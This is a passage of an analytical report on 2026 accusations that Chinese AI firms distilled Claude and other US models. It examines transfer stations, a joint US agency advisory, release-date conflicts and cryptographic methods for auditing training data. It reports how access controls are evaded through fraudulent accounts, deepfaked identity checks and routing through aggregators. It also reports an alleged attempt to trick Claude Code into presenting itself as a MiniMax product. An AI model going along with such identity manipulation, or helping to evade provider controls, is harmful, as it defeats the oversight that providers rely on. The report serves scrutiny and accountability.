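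Benchmarking also produces large, repetitive traffic. A developer that wants to compare its own model with Claude sends both models the same set of questions, often several times, and repeats this when either model changes. It may also have Claude grade the answers. Anthropic saw DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against set criteria and concluded that the grades served as rewards in training, but grading for an evaluation can look much the same.

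One way to distinguish an evaluator from a developer collecting training data is to measure the proportion of prompts that are new. An evaluator needs the same questions each time so that scores are comparable, while a developer collecting training data gains little from repeating questions. Anthropic could publish that proportion without revealing anyone's prompts, but its post doesn't include it.

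Ordinary programming is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that engineers at several Chinese tech companies prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. A coding agent can send a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test, so one person can generate hundreds of exchanges in a day. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba lasted 45 days and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. At 200 exchanges each, 3,200 engineers would produce that daily volume, and Alibaba employs far more people than that. The traffic may not have been ordinary coding, but its volume alone can't rule that out.

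The same engineers told WIRED that they are eager to try each new Anthropic model. That weakens some of the most striking evidence against MiniMax. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller would want the best available teacher, but programmers and benchmarkers would also switch quickly.

Some prompts are better evidence of purpose than the totals are, because they are harder to explain innocently. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Large numbers of requests to explain known answers, spread across unrelated subjects, look much more like an effort to collect training data than like the work of, say, a tutoring company. Anthropic doesn't say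 how many of the 16 million exchanges were like this.

False identities are also weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic bars Chinese companies from its service, so their employees have to evade its controls even to use Claude to fix a bug. A fraudulent account shows that someone broke the access rules, but not that they trained a model on the answers.

### Requests that the provider cannot trace

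Stricter identity checks have not stopped transfer stations. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. According to Qian, some account sellers submit AI-generated documents or deepfakes, and others recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks. Several customers may also share one account, for instance when a reseller divides a $200 monthly subscription among them. A provider's account records therefore don't reliably show who used its model or how many people did.

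Many legitimate services also separate the provider from the user. Cloud companies such as Amazon hold the records of requests they serve. CNAS points out that these companies have less reason than model makers to look for distillation, because they earn money from many competing models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from the companies that Anthropic accused. Inside a cloud company, the security, trust and safety, and sales teams may each hold only part of the evidence.

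When a customer uses an aggregator such as OpenRouter, the requests may appear to the provider to come from the aggregator. The aggregator can also divide one customer's requests among several hosts. OpenRouter knows who the customer is but has no obligation to tell the provider. It offers customers an optional setting that restricts their requests to models whose makers permit distillation. A distiller can also run free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own computers, and then no outside company holds the record that the provider lacks.

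Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. The provider can still check requests as they arrive and may keep billing records, but it cannot search past prompts and answers for a pattern it learns to recognize later. It also cannot recover the answers to test whether a student model trained on them.

The least visible route is to buy other people's past conversations with the model. A transfer station can save every prompt and answer that passes through its server. Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some stations sell access at a loss and profit from these logs. Records of coding sessions would be especially valuable because they show real engineering problems and which solutions worked. Qian could not verify whether operators sell logs systematically or who buys them, but she notes that several datasets of Claude Opus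 4.6's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face with no clear source.

In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) also describes buying conversations as harder to stop than collecting them directly. When thousands of programmers use Claude for their own work and a reseller later sells the transcripts, the prompts look ordinary because they are real coding requests. Anthropic could detect the reseller, but its records would not identify the developer who bought the data.

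Bought answers may not come from the advertised model. Qian explains that a proxy station can charge for Claude Opus and secretly send the request to a cheaper Claude model or to a Chinese one. She cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, in which access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% for Google's own service. A developer could therefore believe it was distilling Claude while training partly on Qwen's answers. The resulting model might show traces of Qwen, although the purchase records would list Claude.

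### What happens after delivery

Anthropic says catching MiniMax during its campaign gave it "unprecedented visibility into the life cycle of distillation attacks", from collecting data to launching a model. But the training in between happened on MiniMax's computers, so Anthropic had to infer it.

The volume of exchanges at least shows what training would have been possible. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Ai2's Olmo 3, by comparison, used about 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. Interconnects concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but reports that training on a particular teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. A company might therefore collect millions of answers, test a sample and abandon the rest.

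In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that fine-tuning sets typically contain around a million prompts with high-quality answers. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are many times that number. Many of them may have been intermediate steps in longer tasks, or text that MiniMax filtered out, so not every exchange in a provider's count should be treated as a training example.

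DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, based on the tokens per exchange assumed in Interconnects. That is less than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates for R1's whole fine-tuning set. CNAS argues that even if the total were divided among the three companies, each part would be orders of magnitude larger than R1's set, but the companies' shares were very unequal. Lambert thinks DeepSeek probably used its exchanges for a small experiment or to start training an internal model.

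The records can still help test whether a released model trained on the answers, because comparing the original answers with fresh ones requires the exact text the suspicious accounts received.

### The cost of keeping and sharing records

A provider that wants to keep the text suspicious accounts received generally has to keep other customers' conversations too, because it doesn't know in advance which conversations will matter. Those conversations may contain unreleased code, business plans or medical questions. Keeping records longer improves the chance of reconstructing a distillation campaign, but it also exposes more people if the records leak or an employee misuses them. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. She described their success at detecting and preventing misuse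 as mixed.

The risks are greater for people who use Claude through a transfer station. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts asked for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably as training data. A Chinese student using a transfer station might ask about the same subjects out of curiosity. A provider that shared whole conversations from a suspicious group of accounts could expose that student along with the distiller.

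Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These indicators can be useful even without the conversations. If Alder and Cedar find the same payment card behind separate groups of accounts, they can connect two campaigns that each looked small. The Frontier Model Forum has begun helping its members exchange information, according to CNAS, although xAI was not a member as of June 2026.

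US antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act make companies cautious about sharing records with each other. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the act restricts when a provider may disclose customers' communications and records. The act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear whether that exception covers routine sharing across the industry. CNAS recommends official guidance that would allow companies to share account indicators, network origins and behavioural patterns, but not personal information about legitimate users.

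It also proposes a shared database of hashes of suspicious prompts, so that companies could find matches without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if the distiller alters one word, and Anthropic says it saw many variations of the same prompts. The companies would need codes that change only slightly when the text does. These codes reveal more about the original prompt, and they could also match two customers who innocently used the same public template.

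Shared indicators can make an accusation look better supported than it is. Anthropic says partners confirmed some of its findings. That would be strong support if a partner identified the same company from its own records. If the partner instead found addresses in its traffic that Anthropic had given it, the match would show that the same network used both services, but only Anthropic's evidence would identify the company. Anthropic doesn't say which happened.

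## How much of the 2026 accusations can outsiders check?

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251a, 2026), contains more details than earlier US accusations, according to Chan's Associated Press report, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Outsiders can compare some of these details with public facts, such as release dates, even if the underlying evidence stays secret.

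### Teachers and students in the advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their claims about five of the companies are:

| Company | Alleged period | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; two Gemini 2.5 previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
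| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Sonnet 4 and Claude Code; Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro and "Gemini 1" | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five from the GPT-5 series | Step 4 |

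According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the sixth company, Z.AI, allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The agencies match a specific teacher model to a specific student model in only two cases. They say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. For DeepSeek, they give one list of teachers for both R1 and V3.

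### Support for each of the four claims

The advisory makes all four claims that an accusation of distillation can contain: collection, identity, use and effect. It gives the most detail on collection. NSA, CISA and FBI describe requests that reached American models through the providers' own services, cloud companies, aggregators and transfer stations. They also describe software that switched routes when a provider blocked one. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* also covers alleged internal routing, metadata removal and usage quota management. These descriptions show providers what to look for, but the two longest entries, for DeepSeek and Moonshot, include no logs, account totals or sample prompts that an outsider could examine.

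The agencies give most of the companies' full legal names but don't explain how they linked the traffic to those companies. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. US intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" for a probability of about 55–80%. The agencies don't qualify their claims about the companies this way, so a reader can't tell whether they are more confident about DeepSeek than about StepFun.

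The agencies name student models but don't explain how they connected these models to the teachers. They could have relied on a developer's internal records, a test of the finished model, or an inference from timing, which would deserve very different degrees of trust.

The accusers argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' work. This infers the effect of distillation from the effort of collecting data, which shows only that the companies expected to benefit.

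Some details suggest the agencies had access to private records. The agencies list what DeepSeek collected under labels such as "legal specialization optimization" and "coach/assistant capabilities", which nobody could derive by testing R1. They also say that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

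The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development, so some of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company in February may have come from ordinary programming rather than distillation.

The agencies do cite a public source for one statement, that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the source they cite, says the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies are right that the figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek had already disclosed that. The report doesn't show that any of the omitted spending went on distillation.

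### DeepSeek's teachers and their release dates

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. At least eight of the twelve teacher models listed for DeepSeek came out after both releases, so they could not have helped train the original versions. But DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may be counting the updates as "R1" and "V3".

| Teacher | Public release | Earliest plausible student |
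|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | V3 update of March 24, or R1 update of May 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | April 2025 | R1 update of May 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | V3.1, August 21 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | V3.1, August 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 5 and 7, 2025 | V3.1 if DeepSeek moved within two weeks, otherwise a later version |
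| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 1 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI has not released models with those exact names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

The updates make most of the list possible, but the list still conflicts with the agencies' claim that DeepSeek distilled these models "between late 2024 and mid-2025". Grok 4 fits that period if July counts as mid-2025, and Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 fit only if August does. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit, since Anthropic released it at the end of September.

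The agencies may have given the wrong end date, or merged lists from several campaigns. In either case, DeepSeek may still have used Sonnet 4.5, perhaps for V3.2. But the sentence cannot be true as written, and anyone with a list of release dates could have caught the error. This error is a reason to be cautious about the other lists, which outsiders mostly can't check.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, but Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro, one of MiniMax's alleged teachers, until November. Only a later version, such as M2.1, could have learned from Gemini 3 Pro. StepFun's entry is consistent because all nine of its alleged teachers were available by the end of 2025.

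### Moonshot's list

Moonshot's 18 entries include GPT-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets anyone run the model and doesn't restrict training on its outputs, so Moonshot could have distilled it on its own computers without using an OpenAI account or a transfer station, or breaching OpenAI's terms of service. The agencies list it alongside closed models without noting this difference.

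Two other entries, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", are the official and popular names of the same model. The list also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before mid-2025. This may be a mistake for GPT-3.5. None of these errors directly affects the most important allegation, which concerns Fable 5.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The US government first made that allegation in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates made this possible.

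A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes his sarcastic conclusion: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Other sources put K3's release on July 16.

The agencies claim only that Moonshot used Fable data to train K3. If Xian's dates are right, Moonshot had two weeks to do this. Pre-training a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer, so Moonshot can't have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. But a company could collect answers and add a round of fine-tuning in two weeks, especially if it already had the accounts and software. In the DistillDetect experiments, 32 examples were enough to leave a recognizable trace in a small model. Xian's reply is therefore strong evidence against the idea that most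 of K3's ability came from Fable, but only weak evidence against the claim that some of Fable's answers went into its training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later threat report from September, bears on both claims. It says that one distillation case involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos class of models. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, says the report accuses Moonshot of forwarding its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, producing more than 23 million exchanges between May and July.

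By Xian's dates, Fable was public for only the last month of that period, and K3 was finished about halfway through that month. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, only Fable exchanges from the first two weeks of July could have helped train the released model. Anthropic could make the accusation much easier to assess by publishing the number of exchanges from those two weeks.

Forwarding also differs from training. If a customer asks Kimi a question and Claude answers it, the customer gets an answer even if nobody saves it. WDEZ, an American radio station's news site, reports that Anthropic also alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek used these answers as training data, but the number of exchanges doesn't establish that they did.

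Outsiders could partly test the forwarding claim because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. An investigator could run a model directly and compare its answers with those that customers saved from the company's service in the same period. If the saved answers resembled Claude's much more than the published model's, that would support Anthropic's account. The comparison would require many saved conversations because Kimi itself sometimes writes like Claude.

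### Behavioural tests of the named pairs

The tests of finished models described earlier provide some independent evidence about these pairings, though most of them examined a different version or teacher.

| Alleged pair | Closest published result | Fit with the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 | Lee and colleagues rated V3's answers 4.10 out of 5 for similarity to GPT-4o | Consistent, but web text could explain it |
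| Several teachers to DeepSeek-R1 | Rawat and colleagues found a signal resembling OpenAI's o1 | o1 is not on the agencies' list |
| GPT-4o to Kimi K2 | When K2 gave a wrong name, it almost always named Claude | Points to another teacher on Moonshot's list |
| Fable 5 to Kimi K3 | Antipov reported that K3 sometimes called itself Claude | Cannot separate Fable from other Claude models |
| Claude and GPT-5 to Qwen | Qwen-Max imitated Claude's refusals under jailbreaks | Too early to result from the alleged campaign |
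| Claude and Gemini to MiniMax M2 | M2.5 gave false names in 82% of conversations in STEMMA | Later version; hidden instructions not ruled out |

The DeepSeek results are the most surprising because Rawat and colleagues concluded that R1 may have learned from o1, which isn't among the twelve teachers in the advisory. The agencies may have listed only the models for which they had records, or R1 may have picked up o1's traits from the web. The published test therefore doesn't corroborate the advisory's list, though both suggest that R1 learned from OpenAI's models.

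Lee and colleagues published jailbreak experiments in early 2025 in which Qwen-Max sounded like Claude. The agencies say Alibaba distilled Claude in late 2025, so that campaign can't explain the earlier result. If Claude's text was reaching Qwen through public data in 2024, a positive test on a newer Qwen model might also be due to public data.

None of the tests covered so far compared K3 with Fable 5 or Step 4 with its alleged teachers. K3's weights are public, so outsiders can in principle get its token probabilities, but running such a large model is expensive. An investigator would also want a version of K3 from before July to use as DistillDetect's reference.

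### How one set of figures spreads

Several reports repeat the same allegations, which can make the evidence seem to come from more sources than it does. In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a report on Chinese distillation. The report's web companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, leads with "44.8M+" Claude exchanges attributed to four Chinese companies. Its chart repeats Anthropic's figures for each company, which add up to 45.35 million.

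SCSP notes the mismatch but doesn't explain it. Rounding is the likely reason. Anthropic's February post gave a total of "over 16 million" for three companies, but its separate figures for them add up to 16.55 million. Adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to the rounded total gives exactly 44.8 million. The difference is harmless, since every figure is a minimum, but it suggests that the headline figure is the sum of totals from two Anthropic announcements rather than a new count of the traffic.

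SCSP notes that the figures are a provider's allegations, "not independently verified counts", and that they cover different periods. People are more likely to quote the large headline number than that note. The headline number was also out of date when SCSP published it. In September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to WDEZ, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, according to 金融界. With the 23 million attributed to Moonshot, the total is about 186 million, more than four times SCSP's headline number.

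Adding the two sets together could count some exchanges twice, because both Alibaba counts include exchanges from May and early June. Neither count confirms the advisory's claim about Alibaba, which concerns late 2025.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, shows how an allegation can come to be treated as fact. It calls it "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, citing Anthropic's February post, OpenAI's memo to Congress and Google's report on attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google's report named no company, so it adds little to the case against Chinese ones. OpenAI's memo does add something because it makes a separate accusation against DeepSeek, but OpenAI didn't publish the underlying records either.

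The same article points out that the US government could restrict exports to a company without proving all four claims. The Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company's activities threaten American interests. Evidence of collection through false accounts might meet that standard even if nobody could show that a particular model improved. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that beliefs about Chinese distillation are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

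### Replies from China

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in general terms. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. These claims could both be true, but how widespread distillation is would matter mainly if Chinese companies had distilled American models.

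The ministry repeated both arguments after the September advisory. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, adds that the advisory provided no evidence and cites the ministry's July claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The public record partly supports that claim, since Nvidia's documentation shows that its Nemotron models draw heavily on Qwen. But Qwen's developers published their models for others to use, whereas the US complaint concerns closed models and false accounts.

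Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China's progress results from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Stan (2026) observes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that this statement does not address the allegations about individual companies or the account of how they routed their requests. As of September 10, Stan knew of no company that had publicly rebutted those details.

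Silence is weak evidence of guilt here. A company might stay quiet on legal advice, or because it can't refute an accusation that identifies no accounts or dates. But the advisory's mistakes about DeepSeek and MiniMax would have been easy to point out, and a company with clean records could have benefited from doing so. DeepSeek gave the most specific earlier response in its *Nature* supplement, where it denied deliberately using OpenAI's text in the last phase of pre-training. It didn't mention Claude, and its denial didn't cover the later updates of R1 and V3.

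### How much distillation contributed

Independent experts have objected to both the evidence and the conclusions officials draw from it. Several of those Shen cites called the July accusation "political" or "reckless" and argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs. The copyright argument is about whether distillation is theft, so it would apply even if Moonshot admitted to distillation. Others, including the researcher Braden Hancock, doubt that distillation can account for K3's advanced abilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

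The government's position has shifted somewhat. In an April memo, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Three months later, Moonshot released K3 and claimed it performed "competitively" with Fable 5 (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Either distillation had worked better than Kratsios expected, or much of K3's strength came from somewhere else.

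Whether distillation is the "core" of these companies' work depends partly on what the word means. It clearly isn't the core by volume. Interconnects' highest estimate for the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February was 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek pre-trained V3 alone on 14.8 trillion. But a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can improve a model's reasoning or coding far more than the same amount of web text. The agencies could be right if "core" refers to this effect on a model's abilities, but showing that would require comparing the model with one trained without the data.

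Even supporters of sanctions accept this limit. Just Security acknowledges that the gain from any particular campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside" and probably varies with the skill being copied and the developer's ability to use the data. It also cites a Brookings Institution view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies approach American performance with much less computing power, and the public evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

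Benchmark scores can't show whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because Chinese engineering could also have narrowed the gap.

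The timing also fits the advisory poorly. The agencies date the earliest of these campaigns to late 2024, but most of the narrowing took place over a period that began more than a year before that, and the gap widened during 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. Earlier distillation that the agencies don't describe could have contributed to the narrowing, and the gap might have grown faster in 2025 without the later campaigns. In a later comparison, SCSP scores Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. That five-point difference is possible whether Claude's outputs contributed a lot, a little, or nothing.

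## Which records would settle a case, and who can obtain them?

The dispute over Fable 5 and Kimi K3 would be much shorter if an investigator could read Moonshot's training records. Companies that train large models keep detailed records so that engineers can restart crashed runs and teams can tell which data helped. If the invented company Birch trained Birch-2 on answers from Alder's model, some of Birch's records should show it.

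### The developer's own files

| Birch's record | What it could prove | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inventory | Birch had Alder's answers and planned to use them | Birch can rename or omit a source, and may never have used a listed dataset |
| Data-loading logs | Which examples entered which run, and in what order | They may identify examples only by file and row number |
| Sequence of checkpoints | When the model began to predict Alder's answers unusually well | Birch can withhold early checkpoints or substitute another run's |
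| Purchase records | Who sold Birch the data or account access, and when | An invoice may say only "annotation services" |
| Internal messages | What staff knew and intended | A plan is not proof that anyone carried it out |

Data-loading logs are the most direct evidence of use, because the program that feeds examples to the model writes them during the run. But an investigator can learn little from an entry such as "file 412, rows 1 to 8,192" if Birch has deleted the file, so they need both the logs and the data. Purchase records and messages are more relevant to the other claims. A payment to the transfer station that ran the 300 accounts would help establish identity, and a message comparing test scores with and without Alder's data would be rare direct evidence of effect.

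A single record is easy to forge, but the forgery is hard to reconcile with all the other records. For example, if Birch deletes a dataset from its inventory, the logs will still show more examples than the remaining datasets can supply.

Records are also more credible if the developer could not have changed them after being accused. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs a training job for an engineer and signs a list of hashes of the files involved. The prototype handles only tables and images. It would also accept a mislabelled dataset, since a hash can show that a file is unchanged but not who wrote the text in it.

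### Matching logs to the training set

Finding Alder's logged answers in the files that Birch's training program read would link the collection of those answers to their use in training. But both companies have reasons not to share these records, since Alder's logs contain customers' conversations and Birch's dataset may be its most valuable secret.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) addresses a related problem, benchmark questions that leak into private training data. It proposes that an outside party coordinate with the developer, which would keep control of its data and make only the overlap statistics public. If a distillation dispute were handled this way, Alder would have to trust a count that Birch had helped to produce.

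Private set intersection avoids some of this trust. It lets two parties find the items that their lists share without revealing the rest. In one classic version, both companies clean their text in the same way and cut it into overlapping runs of, say, 50 words. Each converts every run x into a number h(x) and raises it to a secret power, a for Alder and b for Birch. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. The order makes no difference:

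$$\left(h(x)^a\right)^b=\left(h(x)^b\right)^a$$

Identical runs therefore give identical final numbers, and the secret powers hide everything else. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes the powers impractical to undo. Exchanging ordinary hashes would be less safe, because either company could hash a text it suspected the other held and look for a match.

The computation is practical at this scale. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models*, Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar (2024) used a related method to find duplicate items across 50 parties that each held about 524,000 items. The faster version took 19 minutes and the slower one about two hours.

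Alder should also enter fresh answers to the same prompts as a control. If 40% of the served answers match and almost none of the fresh ones do, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The examiner would still have to exclude text that also appears in public datasets.

Paraphrasing would defeat this kind of matching. Duddu and He (2026) note in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that standard methods find exact or close copies but can't match records by meaning. Their system runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that other software cannot read. A signed message from the hardware lets each party confirm which program is running. Such a model could look for paraphrases of Alder's answers in Birch's data, though both companies would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

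Neither approach stops a party from entering false data. Birch could leave out the incriminating file, and Alder could add text that it never served. Alder can guard against suspicion by publishing a hash of its logs before it sees anything of Birch's. Birch has the harder task of showing that the dataset it entered is the one that produced Birch-2.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier must then decide whether this data produced the final weights. Repeating the whole run would take too much compute, so they combine several checks that need less.

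One is to repeat a few segments. The verifier starts from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result $\hat W_i$ with the reported checkpoint $W_i$:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}$$

The error is the gap between the two results divided by the distance the model moved during the segment. It is rarely zero, because hardware introduces small differences, but it should be small if the transcript is true.

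Another check relies on temporary memorization, in which a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it and then loses the advantage. The verifier can test about 1% of the listed data on nearby checkpoints to see whether the advantage peaks where it should according to the transcript. Finally, the developer must derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset would change the whole order, so Birch could not work backwards from a finished model to a false dataset that fits it.

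In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, these checks exposed transcripts that joined the start of one run to the end of another, and transcripts with invented checkpoints in between. The new checks used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

Secretly added training data is harder to catch. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of training, the memorization check missed it because it tests only declared text. The weights did move unusually far in that segment, and rerunning that segment confirmed the problem. But a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and the scheme does not cover reinforcement learning. Both limits matter for distillation, which often happens in short, late stages of training.

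Alder's logs would help the verifier in a distillation dispute, because they contain the text that Birch may have hidden. The verifier could measure how well each of Birch's checkpoints predicts the logged answers compared with fresh ones. If the checkpoints suddenly began to predict the logged answers better, that would suggest that Birch had trained on them, and roughly when. Choi and colleagues did not test this, but it is a natural extension of their method.

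The transcript must also begin with random weights or with a model whose origin someone else can confirm. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first and on approved data afterwards. If Birch did this and submitted only the later checkpoints, every segment would pass verification.

### What current systems can verify

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a recent version for fine-tuning that a client pays another company to do. The company seals a record of every training step, and only then does the auditor choose which steps to repeat. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s at random, the probability of selecting at least one false step is

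$$1-\binom{N-k}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}$$

Ten random checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of catching a single false step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. Xia and colleagues improve the odds in some cases by checking more of the steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate. For skipped updates, which did not look unusual, the audit took 38% longer than random checking.

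They also repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got exactly the same results as the original runs. With that precision, the auditor doesn't need to allow for hardware noise. But repeating a step confirms only that the company trained on the recorded batch. If the batch contains Alder's answers under another name, the step still passes, so this kind of audit has to be combined with matching.

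The auditor in these schemes sees the data and weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could avoid this disclosure, but they remain impractical for complete training runs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image model. In its own method, the developer commits to the finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

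Alder could use such proofs to compare Birch-2's loss on original and fresh answers without seeing the weights. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a similar test that reveals only whether a text was probably in the training data. The cryptography guarantees that the developer computed the score correctly, but the score is no stronger as evidence of training than one computed on an open model. The auditor must also confirm that the committed model is the one customers use.

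A wrongly accused developer would most like to prove that it did not train on certain data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposed design in which a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip records hashes of the training data and accounts for all the computing done. These records could support such a claim. Both this hardware and sealed records would have to be in place before training, so neither can help with the models named in the 2026 accusations, for which only ordinary records exist.

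### Models from before and after training

Matching depends on finding the teacher's text, but on-policy distillation may involve none, because the student trains on its own answers. Alder's logs would still contain the prompts and answers that Birch sent for grading. *Policy Alignment*, an October study by Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), presents a test of whether a given prompt was used in such training.

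The auditor needs the student from before and after training, and the teacher. The earlier student answers the prompt x several times. At each position c in those answers, the auditor compares both students' next-token probabilities with the teacher's:

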